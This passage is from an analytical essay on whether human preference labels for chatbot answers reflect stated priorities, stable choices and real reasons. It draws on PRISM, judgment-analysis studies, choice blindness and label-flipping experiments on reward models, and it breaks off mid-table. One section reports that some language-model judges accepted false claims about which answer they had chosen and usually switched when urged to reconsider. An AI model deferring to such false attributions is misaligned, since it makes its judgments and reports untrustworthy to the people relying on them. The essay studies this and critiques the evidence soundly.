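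When the site decides something at random, the records should also include the options it could have chosen and their probabilities. compar:IA's public data show which answers were replays, but not which fresh answers the site could have replaced with replays. Chen and colleagues had to work this out from earlier conversations, and they couldn't use 509 of the 8,604 replays because some of those conversations were missing from the public data.

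## Do people reward the attributes they say matter to them?

Many chatbots have a settings page where people can describe the answers they want, such as accurate, creative or concise ones. This helps only if people prefer answers with the attributes they name. Researchers can check this by comparing each person's stated priorities with the attributes that go with their higher ratings.

### Estimating the weights behind a judgment

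Psychologists have for decades used a method called judgment analysis to compare what people say matters to them with what predicts their ratings. A person rates many cases that differ in several visible properties, called cues. A regression on the ratings estimates how much weight each cue had. The person then reports how much each cue mattered, and the researcher compares the reported weights with the estimated ones.

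Evans, Harries and colleagues (1995), in *General practitioners' tacit and stated policies*, compared the prescribing judgments of family doctors around Plymouth, England, with the doctors' own accounts of what influenced them. Each doctor read 130 invented cases of patients with raised cholesterol and marked how likely they would be to prescribe a cholesterol-lowering drug. Each case listed 13 cues, including cholesterol level, diabetes and smoking. The researchers generated the cases at random so that no two cues were strongly correlated. Afterwards, the doctors said which way each cue had influenced them and rated how much, from 0 to 10.

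A group of 34 doctors reported the cues they had ignored more accurately than the cues they had used. Of these doctors, 31 said that a family history of heart disease had made them more likely to prescribe, but it had a statistically clear effect on the ratings of only 7 of the 33 with usable data. When doctors said they had ignored a cue, its estimated weight was usually close to zero.

Counting only clear effects probably overstates the doctors' lack of insight, because 130 cases are too few to detect small effects. If the cues explain half the variation in a doctor's ratings, a cue needs a weight of about 0.13 to be statistically significant. The average weight of family history was 0.06, so many doctors may have used it slightly. The doctors still overrated its influence, giving it a median rating of 7, compared with 9 for cholesterol, which had about six times the average weight.

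### Inferring qualities from visible cues

The doctors saw every cue as a labelled line on a screen, but someone reading a chatbot's answer about vitamin D has no such label for factual accuracy and has to infer it from visible cues such as numbers, detail and a confident tone. This kind of inference is the idea behind the psychologist Egon Brunswik's lens model.

Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, express the model as two regressions on the same cues. One predicts the person's judgment, and the other predicts the truth. If the errors of the two regressions are unrelated, then

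r = G × Rₑ × Rₛ

Here r is the correlation between the judgments and the truth. Rₑ measures how well the cues predict the truth, and Rₛ how well they predict the person's judgments. G is the correlation between the two sets of predictions, so it is high if the person weights the cues in line with how well each predicts the truth. If visible cues predict accuracy poorly, with Rₑ at 0.4, the judgments of a reader with G and Rₛ both at 0.8 would have a correlation of only 0.26 with actual accuracy.

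Karelaia and Hogarth gathered results from 259 judgment tasks, in which people's judgments had an average correlation of 0.55 with the truth. One regression predicted the judgments from the measured cues, and another predicted the truth from the same cues. The errors of the two regressions had a correlation of 0.13 when people had to find the cues themselves, compared with 0.03 when researchers supplied them. This suggests that people were using information the researchers hadn't measured, which seems just as likely when they read chatbot answers.

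The lens model complicates any test of stated priorities. Suppose a reader cares most about facts and assumes that long answers are well informed. A regression on features of the text may give a large weight to length and none to the researcher's measure of factuality, even though the reader is rewarding answers that seem factual.

### Three questions about the same attributes

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) allows such a test because its participants answered three questions about each of seven attributes. Before talking to any model, participants moved a slider to show how far they agreed with statements such as "It is important that an AI language model produces factual and informative responses". The other statements were about helpfulness, good writing, safety, creativity, covering several viewpoints and reflecting the participant's values.

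Participants then held about six conversations each. In each one, up to four models answered the opening prompt, and the participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". After the conversation, participants rated how well their top answer had performed on each attribute and how important that attribute had been to their choice. For each attribute, PRISM therefore records how much participants said it mattered to them, how well they thought the answer performed on it, and how much they said it influenced their choice.

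Perceived performance and stated reasons were strongly correlated for every attribute except safety, but stated priorities were only weakly correlated with either. Kirk and colleagues suggest several explanations for the weak correlations. Someone who cares about safety may never ask a question where safety is at issue, or may think that none of the answers is safe. People may also find it hard to say what they want in general, or may say what they think researchers want to hear.

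The average slider setting was about 89 out of 100 for both helpfulness and factuality, which also left little room for differences between people. Stated reasons are self-reports too, so a weak correlation between them and the sliders doesn't show which attributes affected the ratings.

### Comparing answers to the same prompt

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, from October 2026, estimates the weights from 1,396 PRISM participants' ratings of 29,347 answers to opening prompts. The researchers measured twelve features of each answer by computer, including seven designed to stand for the seven attributes in the survey. The other five, which the survey had not asked about, were length, lists and headings, positive wording, praise for the user, and refusals or disclaimers.

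Their regression has the form

rating = conversation baseline + Σ (weight × feature) + model + position + error

Each conversation has its own baseline, so the weights depend only on differences between answers that one person rated for one prompt. If a strict rater gives a short answer 40 and a long one 50, and a generous rater gives 80 and 90, both count as a 10-point advantage for the longer answer. The model term controls for which model wrote each answer, so the weights are within-model effects, as in style control.

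Length had the largest weight, with each standard deviation increase associated with 5.56 more points (standard error 0.31). The same increase was associated with 3.69 more points for similarity to the prompt, 1.93 more for lists and headings, and 2.14 fewer for refusal language. Phrases urging caution had almost no association (0.05).

Kirk and colleagues tried to prevent length from confounding people's preferences by telling the models to answer in about 50 words. Length still had the largest weight, and the five features missing from the survey explained at least as much of the variation in ratings as the seven designed to match it.

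### Do priorities predict the weights?

The researchers then let each feature's weight vary with the person's priorities:

weight = β + γS

S is how far the person rated the attribute above or below their own average for all seven attributes, divided by the spread of their ratings. This prevents people who rate every attribute highly from appearing to prioritise everything. If people reward what they prioritise, γ should be positive.

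γ averaged 0.09 across the seven attributes, with a standard error of 0.08, so it could easily be zero. The clearest sign of a link was for helpfulness, where people who rated it one unit higher gave similarity to the prompt an extra 0.69 points, though with seven tests that could be chance. With the unadjusted slider scores, the link for helpfulness remained statistically significant after correcting for the seven tests.

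Most of the text measures, however, correlated only weakly with participants' impressions of the attributes. The table shows the correlation for each measure, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Attribute | Text measure | Link to people's impression | Feature with the strongest link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual and informative | Numbers and capitalised words | 0.01 | Length (0.09) |
| Helpful and relevant | Similarity to the prompt | 0.01 | Lists and headings (0.07) |
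| Safe | Phrases urging caution | -0.01 | Coherence (0.04) |
| Creative | Varied vocabulary | 0.01 | Lists and headings (0.06) |
| Several viewpoints | Phrases such as "some people argue" | 0.08 | Length (0.09) |
| Well written and coherent | No cut-off or repeated text | 0.09 | Coherence (0.09) |
| Reflects my values | Similarity to the person's self-description | 0.02 | Refusal language (-0.04) |

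Even the strongest links are weak, partly because participants gave these impressions only for the answer they had rated highest, and most of those scores were high.

These measures are so poor that the test would probably have missed a real link. Suppose that people who prioritise factuality give *perceived* factuality an extra point, and that the text measure correlates with perceived factuality at 0.1. The expected γ for the text measure is then 0.1, barely more than its standard error. So an estimate of 0.09 is compatible with people following their priorities quite well.

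To measure perception more directly, the researchers calculated how other participants had perceived each model on each attribute. They built these profiles from half the participants and tested them on the other half, so nobody's own impressions could affect the result. They also removed the part of each impression that the rater's own priorities predicted. With these profiles, the average γ was 0.93 (standard error 0.23). People who ranked factuality high gave relatively higher ratings to models that others had found factual.

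A third measure combined all twelve text features, weighted by how well they predicted people's impressions. Its γ was 0.42, between the values for the other two measures. With all three measures in one regression, the coefficients were 0.00 for the original text measures, 0.33 for the combination and 0.85 for the profiles.

At least part of the link is specific to the attribute people named. The 0.93 might also partly reflect a general preference for good models, because models that people found factual also tended to seem helpful and well written. When the researchers paired each priority with the profile for a different attribute, γ averaged -0.06. When they instead removed each model's general quality from the profiles, γ was 0.29 (standard error 0.08).

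The link is also too small to be much use in practice. In a typical conversation, the best and worst answers were 52 points apart. A model that predicted which of two answers people would rate higher was right 65.8% of the time, and adding their priorities and the profiles to the model improved this by 0.02 percentage points.

### Asking for shorter answers

The survey never asked about length, but some participants brought it up in the comments they wrote after each conversation. A word-pattern search for requests such as "too long" or "more detail" found that 7% of participants asked for shorter answers at least once and 24% asked for longer ones.

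People who asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their ratings. This held even when the researchers used only comments from earlier conversations, so the ratings being predicted couldn't have prompted the requests. By extrapolation, someone who had asked for shorter answers after every earlier conversation would still rate longer answers higher, but would give length a weight of about 2 points instead of 5.56.

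Judging by a sample that an independent reader checked, the word patterns missed about four in five requests, and around a quarter of the comments they flagged weren't requests. Such errors usually make a measured link look weaker, though they can exaggerate it in a particular dataset.

Comments people wrote after a conversation did not predict how much weight their ratings gave to length in that conversation, which is surprising if the comments reflect their tastes. Perhaps people who picked the longest answer then had to continue with a wordy model, and so asked for brevity in their comments even though they had just favored length in their ratings.

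The seven relative priorities added no detectable information about how much weight people gave to length. To learn how long answers should be, it therefore seems more promising for developers to ask people about length than to ask how much they value being informed. But comments about length and formatting improved predictions of people's choices by only 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of general preferences, with no personal information, improved them by 1.11 points. PRISM-X, a follow-up with returning participants, also found only marginal gains from personal data.

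### Stated reasons follow impressions

Participants' stated reasons for a choice were only weakly related to the measured features of the answers. People rated an attribute 0.55 standard deviations more important as a reason when they perceived performance on it as one standard deviation higher. The same difference in the text measure matched to that attribute corresponded to an increase of only 0.01, and in length to an increase of 0.03.

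Each reason people gave for picking an answer was linked mainly to their impression of the same attribute. If they had marked everything high for an answer they liked, each reason would have been linked to all seven impressions, so a general good impression can't account for the 0.55. The link was weakest for safety, which makes sense because an answer can be safe without safety being the reason anyone picked it.

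But PRISM asked about performance and reasons together, in nearly the same words and about the same answer. Someone who had just marked an answer as well written might also mark good writing as a reason, just to be consistent. People may also work out their reasons after the fact, as the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977.

People can give a sincere and accurate reason for a choice without mentioning the cue that influenced them. Someone who says "I chose it because it was factual" may be truthfully reporting an impression that came from the answer's length. Developers who want to know whether their labels favor longer answers have to measure length, because they can't learn this from the stated reasons.

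### Why priorities and ratings might not match

The researchers consider four explanations for the weak link between priorities and text measures. One is that people have poor insight into what they reward. PRISM has too few ratings per person to test this properly. Its participants rated an average of 21 answers to opening prompts, and the features of those answers were often correlated, whereas the Plymouth doctors each judged 130 cases with nearly independent cues. *Capturing judgement strategies in risk assessments with improved quality of clinical information*, a study of nurses, points out that correlated cues require many judgments, which may bore participants and change how they judge.

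When the researchers split each participant's conversations into two random halves, the weights estimated from one half had almost no correlation with those from the other (about 0.02). The weights are therefore too uncertain to show whether they match a particular participant's priorities. *Drift* (2025), which presents a method for personalising answers, uses PRISM only for qualitative comparisons, partly because PRISM has too little data from each person to build reliable individual reward models.

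People seem to differ in their preferences, though the data can't show who prefers what. Relative to the spread of each person's own ratings, the weight on length averaged 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 across people. If the weights follow a bell curve, about 9% of people prefer the shorter answer when the other features are equal. This estimate relies on a statistical model of how tastes vary, and a method with fewer assumptions was too imprecise to confirm it.

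Poor measures are a better-supported explanation. The text-based measures barely matched what people perceived, and measures based on perception were more strongly linked to people's stated priorities.

However, aggregation could explain some of this pattern. A model's profile averages many people's impressions, so random errors largely cancel out, while a count of capitalised words in one 50-word answer is very noisy. The profiles may therefore do better because they are more reliable, whether or not people think in terms of perceived attributes. They also describe only the answers people chose, which may not be typical of the model.

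The weight on length also varied with context. It was 1.68 points higher in conversations about controversial topics than in unguided ones, and it rose with the length of the prompt. A single statement about what matters in general can't reflect these changes. But the researchers estimated them across all participants, so the estimates don't explain why some people's stated priorities match their ratings better than others' do.

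The evidence suggests that poor measures are at least part of the explanation, but it can't separate their effect from that of aggregation or rule out that people have poor insight into their own preferences. The design is also observational, so people who prioritise factuality may like something else about the models that others find factual, and nobody checked whether the answers were correct. Researchers could run an experiment that varies accuracy and length independently, after asking people how much they care about each.

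The results may also be out of date. All the models are from 2023, and the length limit cut off about 13% of the answers mid-sentence. Extra length may affect preferences less when every answer is complete.

### Readers' tastes in fiction

*LiteraryTaste* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) collected many more choices from each person. Sixty readers first answered a survey about their reading habits, their favourite genres and how important qualities such as rich characters or surprising plots were to them. Each reader then chose the passage they preferred from each of 100 pairs of short literary passages, some written by language models. The readers agreed with each other only slightly more than they would have by chance.

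Chung and colleagues tried to predict each reader's choices on new pairs. A model trained on 90 of the reader's own choices was right 75.7% of the time. The best method based on the survey answers was right 62.4% of the time, or 63.4% for readers whose choices it had never seen. The researchers conclude that stated tastes are of limited use for predicting choices.

The gap between these figures is probably exaggerated. The researchers tested each personal model on ten pairs at a time, after each of ten rounds of training, and kept the round with the best test score. Guessing on ten pairs would get five right on average, but the best of ten independent attempts would average about 7.4. Successive rounds of training aren't independent, so the inflation is smaller, but it could still be large. A simpler regression on the reader's own choices, without this selection, was right about 62% of the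 time, the same as the survey method.

Stated tastes may still have added very little, because much of that 62% could come from tastes that readers share. When a language model guessed which passage people in general would prefer, it matched the majority of three readers in about 68% of pairs. Judging by how often the readers agreed, each one sided with the majority in roughly 78% of pairs. A guess made without any information about an individual reader would therefore match that reader's choice about 60% of the time (0.68 × 0.78 + 0.32 × 0.22). The same model scored 61.4% when it had the reader's survey answers.

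Chung and colleagues suggest that the survey may have missed important tastes or contained misleading information, or that 60 readers may be too few. The sample is probably too small for the trained models, since the survey and background questions gave them 93 numbers per reader, more than the number of readers.

Readers' choices did seem to match some of their specific stated tastes. In one group of nine readers who made similar choices, all nine had said they liked crime, mystery or thrillers, and their choices favoured suspense. But readers overall also favoured suspense, and the researchers found this match by searching many survey answers after grouping the readers.

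## Can people say why they chose a particular answer?

People may know why they made one particular choice even if they can't say what they value in answers generally, because they have just read both answers and have little to remember. But to correctly name a feature that drove their choice, they also have to know whether they would have chosen differently without that feature, which they never get to observe.

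### Four identical pairs of stockings

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people often can't observe what influenced them. When asked for a reason, they infer a plausible cause from theories they largely share with other people. Someone who enjoyed a party may say they liked the guests, because that is why people usually enjoy parties. The reason may be correct, but only because the theory happens to fit in their case.

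In an experiment presented as a consumer survey, 52 passers-by said which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People picked the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, perhaps because they looked from left to right and held off choosing until the end. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewers suggested it, nearly everyone denied it.

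Nisbett and Wilson admit that some people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. The choice was also unusual because the items were identical, so no reason based on quality could have been right. Two chatbot answers, by contrast, usually have real differences that people can report.

Another of their experiments is closer to judging chatbot answers. Students watched an interview with a teacher who had a European accent and was either warm or cold. Most who saw the warm version found his accent, appearance and mannerisms attractive, while most who saw the cold version found them irritating. The second group said these traits had made them dislike the teacher, when in fact their dislike had made the traits irritating. Similarly, someone who likes an answer may judge it more accurate as a result, then sincerely give accuracy as the reason for choosing it.

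### Would an outsider give the same reasons?

If people explain their choices with shared theories, an outsider should be able to give the same explanations. Nisbett and another colleague, Bellows, tested this. They varied five details in a job applicant's file, such as whether she had an excellent academic record or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. Participants read a version of the file, judged the applicant, and said how each detail had affected their judgments. Other people guessed the effects without reading a file.

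| Judgment | Correlation between participants' reports and the true effects | Correlation between participants' reports and outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| How much they liked her | -0.31 | 0.89 |

Participants accurately reported what affected their judgments of intelligence, where everyone knows what ought to count, and outsiders guessed these effects just as accurately. For the other judgments, participants' reports matched the outsiders' guesses much better than they matched the true effects.

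But each correlation is based on only five details. The 95% interval for the 0.14 correlation runs from about -0.85 to 0.91, so participants' reports on sympathy could have been very good or very bad. In a 1978 reply, Smith and Miller objected to the statistical tests, reanalysed the data and found clear evidence that participants had access to their mental processes. They also argued that Nisbett and Wilson had stated their position in a way that no evidence could refute, and had never defined the processes that people supposedly can't report. They thought it more useful to ask when people have access than whether they do.

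*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) adds that the comparison with outsiders is confounded, because someone can give the same explanation as an outsider without guessing at it. For example, if a model refuses a harmless request and the user picks the other answer, both the user and an onlooker will blame the refusal. Both will probably be right, even if only the user remembers being annoyed by it.

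### What people can remember noticing

*Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980) explains when to trust people's reports of their own thinking. People can report what they were paying attention to, especially while it is still in short-term memory. If they never paid attention to something, they have to infer its influence. For example, a voter who thinks "that date is wrong" while reading an answer can report the thought a moment later, but one swayed by the answer's position on the screen may not have thought about the position at all.

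Ericsson and Simon cite a card-sorting experiment in which people stated their rule before placing each card. They broke that rule in only 11 of 34,408 trials.

They also argue that Nisbett and Wilson's evidence came from questions people couldn't answer from memory. For example, people can't remember why they behaved differently from a group they never saw. Another objection, that researchers often asked too late, is less convincing. Nisbett and Wilson write that in almost all of these studies people gave their reasons immediately, often within seconds.

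The two sides agree on a good deal. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know what they were paying attention to and how they evaluated it, and Ericsson and Simon accept that people often infer causes. On either account, people's reasons should be most reliable for conspicuous differences that clearly affect quality, such as a refusal or code that doesn't run, and least reliable for position, order and delivery.

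People can notice part of a text and wrongly believe that it affected their response. Nisbett and Wilson had students read an extract from a novel, with or without a passage about a baby's messy crib. Of those who read the passage, 86% said it had increased the extract's emotional impact, but students who read the extract without it reported the same impact.

### Explaining a choice they didn't make

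Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) say in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know* that the debate stalled partly because researchers had no clear examples of true and false reasons to compare. The same group had found a way to produce some false reasons.

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005), 120 people looked at 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and pointed to the face they found more attractive in each pair. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had picked it. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the other photograph.

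People noticed only 13% of the 354 swaps at the time. Counting everything they reported in interviews afterwards, they noticed at most 26%. The researchers call this failure to notice choice blindness. Independent raters found the reasons people gave after a swap just as detailed, emotional and confident as those they gave for their real choices. Some people praised a feature that only the swapped-in face had, so it can't have been the reason for their choice. Others described the face they had originally picked, for example by praising the smile of a woman who wasn't smiling in the photograph they were holding.

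The stockings experiment showed that position influenced the group, but not which people it influenced, since any one person might have picked the rightmost pair anyway. Choice blindness experiments can show that a particular person gave a false reason, because that person is explaining a choice they didn't make. The 2006 paper compared the wording of 228 explanations of real choices with 163 given after unnoticed swaps and found very few differences.

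### Swapped chatbot answers

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 online workers each choose between two short answers from HH-RLHF 20 times. After ten of these choices, a new page showed one answer under a heading stating that the worker had selected it, and the worker was asked to justify the choice in writing. In four of these ten cases, the answer shown was the one the worker had rejected. The page didn't show the other answer or whether the displayed one had been A or B.

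Workers objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected. Their justifications for the undetected swaps were similar in length and timing to those for their real choices. Language models sorted all 200 justifications by content, and Wu reports checking the results by hand.

| Justification | Number | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects to the swap | 18 | 9.0% | The worker says this isn't the answer they selected |
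| Fits the original choice | 69 | 34.5% | Praises details about Columbus that only the original answer gave |
| Fits the swapped-in answer | 42 | 21.0% | "It provides a clear list of steps", when only the swapped-in answer had one |
| Generic | 71 | 35.5% | Calls the answer good without saying anything specific |

The 42 justifications based on the swapped-in answer are the clearest cases of people giving reasons that can't have caused their choice. One worker chose an answer that linked the name Lucifer to the planet Venus. The page then swapped in an answer that called Lucifer itself a planet, and the worker praised it for being specific and accurate.

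The 42 may be an undercount. A second round of checks covered only the justifications classed as fitting the swapped-in answer, so it could remove cases from that group but not add any.

Wu also tested 15 language models as judges. Each model chose an answer and explained why, then received a calmly worded message that credited it with the opposite choice. Nine models accepted this in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six in 4% to 33%. When the models had given a choice without an explanation, four of them accepted the false claim significantly more often. For DeepSeek-R1, the rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Some models had apparently relied on their earlier explanation, which was still in the conversation, whereas the human workers had only their memory. When the message named the right choice but urged the model to reconsider, a typical model changed its choice about 91% of the time.

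### What an unnoticed swap can tell us

A fluent justification is weak evidence that the attributes it mentions drove the choice. A justification is good evidence of a cause only if people would be less likely to write it when that cause was absent. Wu's workers wrote justifications for answers they had rejected just as quickly as for answers they had chosen, and at similar length.

Someone can compare two answers carefully, choose the better one, and a minute later fail to recognise which it was, so missing the swap doesn't mean the original choice was arbitrary. The most common specific justifications fitted the original choice. Wu sees these as a sign of implicit memory, but a simpler explanation is that some workers remembered their reason and typed it without rereading the page. They would have missed the swap even if they knew exactly why they had chosen.

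The workers agreed with the dataset's existing labels on only 56.1% of pairs. That is close to the rate expected from guessing, but it could also occur if two people shared a taste and each followed it 67.5% of the time (0.675² + 0.325² ≈ 56%). Researchers would have to ask the same people again to find out how stable their choices were.

Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) report in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* that people in such experiments can also come to like the swapped-in option more. Their original preference may therefore have been weak rather than absent.

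Fifty people is a small sample, but it is enough to show that most swaps went undetected. Wu gives a 95% interval of 86% to 94%, calculated as if the 200 trials were independent. But all 18 objections came from 11 people, so the margin is probably five or six points either way instead of four.

It is harder to tell how many workers were really unaware. Nine who never objected described the swaps in a questionnaire afterwards, bringing the number who showed some awareness to 20 of the 50. Workers also counted as not noticing if they criticised the displayed answer without saying it wasn't the one they had chosen. The page stated that the worker had selected this answer, so someone who doubted it could easily have assumed they had misclicked. Paid workers who want to finish a task also have little reason to object.

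People shown swapped photographs may also have noticed the swap without saying so. Johansson told the British Psychological Society's Digest that interviews had ruled out that people were simply afraid to speak up. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) measured people's pupils to look for swaps that they noticed but didn't report, and Wu takes their work to suggest that some people do notice swaps without reporting them.

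Wu argues that the difference doesn't matter for training, because a worker who notices the swap but says nothing produces the same corrupted label. But the workers made their choices before the swap, and ordinary labelling has no swaps, so the experiment is better evidence about the justifications than about the labels. Professional labelling sites often keep both answers on the screen, which should make a swap easier to spot.

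### Flipping labels at random

Wu tested how much unstable labels would matter by training reward models on HH-RLHF after swapping the winner and loser in a random share of the pairs. For a small model, DeBERTa, flipping 16.3% of the labels halved the average gap between the rewards of the chosen and rejected answers in new pairs. For a larger model, Gemma-2-2B, halving the gap took 32.6%.

Accuracy at picking the answer people preferred fell by only 0.9 percentage points when 10% of the labels were flipped. It fell by 2.5 points with 20% flipped and 4.5 points with 30%. A developer who checked only accuracy might not notice the flipped labels.

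The Bradley-Terry model explains most of this. If a share p of people prefer answer A and a share s of labels are flipped at random, A's recorded share of wins is

(1 − s)p + s(1 − p)

With p at 80% and s at 20%, A wins 68% of the recorded votes. The gap in strength falls by almost half, from 1.39 to 0.75, but A is still the favourite. Random flips make every preference look weaker, but they don't reverse any unless more than 50% of votes are flipped. A smaller gap is therefore partly a correct reading of noisier labels.

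The drop in accuracy understates how many predictions changed, though. With 10% of labels flipped, the reward model changed its predicted winner in about 11% of test pairs, but accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, so about 6% of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and about 5% from wrong to right. Some of these changes would probably have happened even if Wu had changed only the random seed.

Wu also used the reward models to select the best of up to 64 answers, and judged the selections with the model trained on unflipped labels. With half the labels flipped, selection was no better than picking at random, as expected, because such labels contain no information. The scores this reward model gave its selections still rose as the number of answers grew. This would happen even with random scores, because the highest of 64 tends to be higher than the highest of eight.

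Random flips only roughly imitate unstable human choices, because they are spread evenly across all pairs, while people are probably most likely to change their minds when two answers are about equally good. Wu therefore also flipped 30% of labels selectively. Flipping the pairs with the smallest reward gaps nearly destroyed the reward signal, while flipping those with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. This is surprising, since reversing the clearest labels should mislead a model more, and the experiment needs repeating.

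Human choices can also shift in a consistent direction. Suppose 60% of people prefer a short answer to a long one. If 15% of the labels are flipped at random, the short answer still wins 57% of the votes. If instead the way the page presents the answers leads 15% of all voters to switch from the short answer to the long one, the short answer gets only 45%. Collecting more labels would average out the random flips, but with the consistent shift it would only reinforce the reward model's incorrect prediction that people prefer the long answer.

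The 91% measures how often people failed to object to a swap, so it can't be used as a flip rate, which is how often they would choose differently a second time.

### Using written reasons

Written reasons can suggest what to test. If many people say they chose an answer for its list of steps, researchers can make pairs of answers that differ only in whether they include the list and see whether the votes change. The test has to use new choices because an explanation can fit old ones without predicting anything. Prolific found this when it scored conversations without revealing the winner.

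People's reasons also help show how they perceived an answer, since in PRISM the reasons closely matched their impressions of it. Researchers can ask some people for their impressions before they choose, so that the choice doesn't affect those impressions.

Written reasons can also help to check attributes that an algorithm has discovered. Movva and colleagues, for example, found a match for 60.4% of written explanations. But a feature that nobody mentions may still drive people's choices, as the position of the stockings did.

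How researchers ask affects how well people can explain their choices. Following Ericsson and Simon, researchers should ask right after each choice what the person was thinking about, instead of asking for a general account at the end. Keeping both answers on the screen would also make people less likely to mix them up.

Nisbett and Wilson suggest that researchers also ask people what they think influences others, and check whether people's accounts of their own choices predict the true effects any better than these guesses do. This control would suit preference labelling well. A second group could see the same pairs of answers, learn which one somebody else chose, and guess why. If 40% of the people who made the choices cite accuracy, and 39% of the people guessing do too, those who chose may still be right, but the researchers have learned little from their reasons that an onlooker couldn't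 have guessed.

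## Do labels hold on another day and in ordinary use?

Researchers need a retest, in which the same person judges the same pair again, to find out how often people change their choice.

A label can stay the same on a retest and still be a poor guide to ordinary use. Someone may prefer the more detailed answer every time a researcher asks, yet find it too long to follow while fixing a leaking pipe. The ecological validity of labels is the degree to which they match what people choose, keep using or benefit from outside the rating task.

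### The same pairs three days later

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people judged answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history. A model answered each question twice, once with access to facts about the person and once without. People could rate either answer as much better or slightly better, or the two as about the same.

Ten people returned three days later and repeated 75 judgments without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 cases, or 68%. The rate was 74% for answers they had first called much better and 59% for those they had called slightly better. With so few people, that gap could easily be due to chance, and the overall rate is uncertain by at least ten points either way. A tie in the second session counted as a change, so some changes may not have been reversals.

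Two different patterns would produce the same 68%. People might have a favourite in every pair and pick it 80% of the time. Two choices on the same pair would then match with probability 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%. Or people might have firm preferences in 36% of pairs and choose at random in the other 64%. Half of the random choices would match by chance, so the total would be 36% + 32%, or 68%. All the labels contain some information about the person's taste under the first pattern, but only 36% do under the second.

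Totals over many people can be stable in either case, because random changes average out. *LLMAdBench* (2026) collected people's choices between ways of placing advertisements in chatbot answers, repeatedly split those choices into random halves, and estimated the group's preferences from each half. The reliability was 0.975 when the advertisements were labelled and 0.966 when they weren't, where 1 would be perfect. But both halves came from the same task, so anything about the task that pushed everyone in one direction would affect both.

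People may be more consistent when they describe answers than when they choose between them. Annotators in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) rated how similar two answers were on a five-point scale. After a substantial delay, they rated some pairs again with the answers in reverse order, and no rating moved by more than one point. On a five-point preference scale, changing from "A slightly better" to "B slightly better" is a move of two points, so preferences that moved by at most one point would never reverse.

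### Having no preference and having a weak one

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should treat random choices differently from weak preferences. They sort responses into four kinds, drawing on decades of survey research in which people's opinions on political issues were nearly unrelated to the opinions they gave months later.

| Kind of response | How it comes about | How to detect it |
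|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The person has no preference but answers anyway | Ask the same question on another occasion |
| Constructed preference | The person forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | Ask the same question in different words |
| Measurement artifact | The person misreads the task, misuses the scale or doesn't pay attention | Reverse the order of the answers, or include obvious failures |
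| Genuine preference | The person has a real view, though perhaps not a settled one | Look for consistency across all these checks and across related questions |

They would discard non-attitudes, improve the questions that produce constructed preferences, fix the task or screen raters where there are artifacts, and train on genuine preferences. They accept that picking A in 75% of contexts can reasonably be treated as a weak preference for A, but they object to treating every inconsistency this way. None of the checks can detect people who each understand "helpful" differently but apply their own meaning consistently.

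### "Hello" rated 10, 50 and 100

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for these kinds of response in existing data by searching PRISM for cases where one person had given scores at least 15 points apart to the same answer from the same model. They found 44, which they read and classified.

They classified 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes. For example, one person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. Another 14 were constructed preferences. In one of these, a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model got scores of 87 and 54, and a reader could see that answer as balanced or evasive. Four were artifacts, including a score of 47 for an answer that only repeated the prompt. The last was a genuine but unsettled view.

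Some of the 44 may not be retests. After the opening turn, PRISM participants rated two answers from the same model side by side, and these could be identical. One of the 44 is a reply to the message "Thank you, that sounds like very helpful advice", which few people would type twice word for word. A participant who saw two identical replies might have scored them differently just to pick one and move on.

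Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that the classification is a matter of interpretation, and that they can't infer how common non-attitudes are from a sample of inconsistent cases. They also report that a typical PRISM participant gave conflicting scores to 56% of the similar pairs they rated, but most of these pairs are probably different answers to the same prompt, which people are supposed to score differently. In a robustness check, they count 43,933 pairs of ratings by the same person on near-identical prompts. PRISM has about 29,000 answers to opening prompts, mostly in sets of four. Each set of four makes six pairs, so pairing the answers to each prompt would give about 44,000 pairs, nearly the same number.

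The second dataset, PluriHarms, gives better evidence about wording. Its 100 annotators rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of prompts that they judged to make the same request in different words. An annotator's two ratings for a pair differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another wording of it.

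The average ratings for the two reactor prompts differed by 15 points, so many annotators may have seen a real difference between the two requests. The averages for two prompts about software security differed by only 1 point, although 22% of annotators rated them more than 30 points apart. Those differences went in both directions and cancelled out.

### What the filter removes

Ghafouri and colleagues then tested whether inconsistent annotators change a prompt's overall label. They simulated panels of five annotators and labeled a prompt harmful if most of the panel rated it above 50. Using only the more consistent half of the annotators flipped the label for 18.6% of prompts.

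Whether this removes noise or a kind of person depends on how they measured inconsistency. They didn't use repeated ratings. They sorted the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated

inconsistency ratio = variance of a person's ratings within a theme / variance expected for random sets of that person's ratings

A low ratio means the person gave similar ratings to all the prompts in a theme. But prompts within a theme can differ in how harmful they are. Suppose two people rate five prompts about privacy, from mild to severe, and the variance of each person's random sets is 1,225.

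| Person | Ratings | Variance | Inconsistency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
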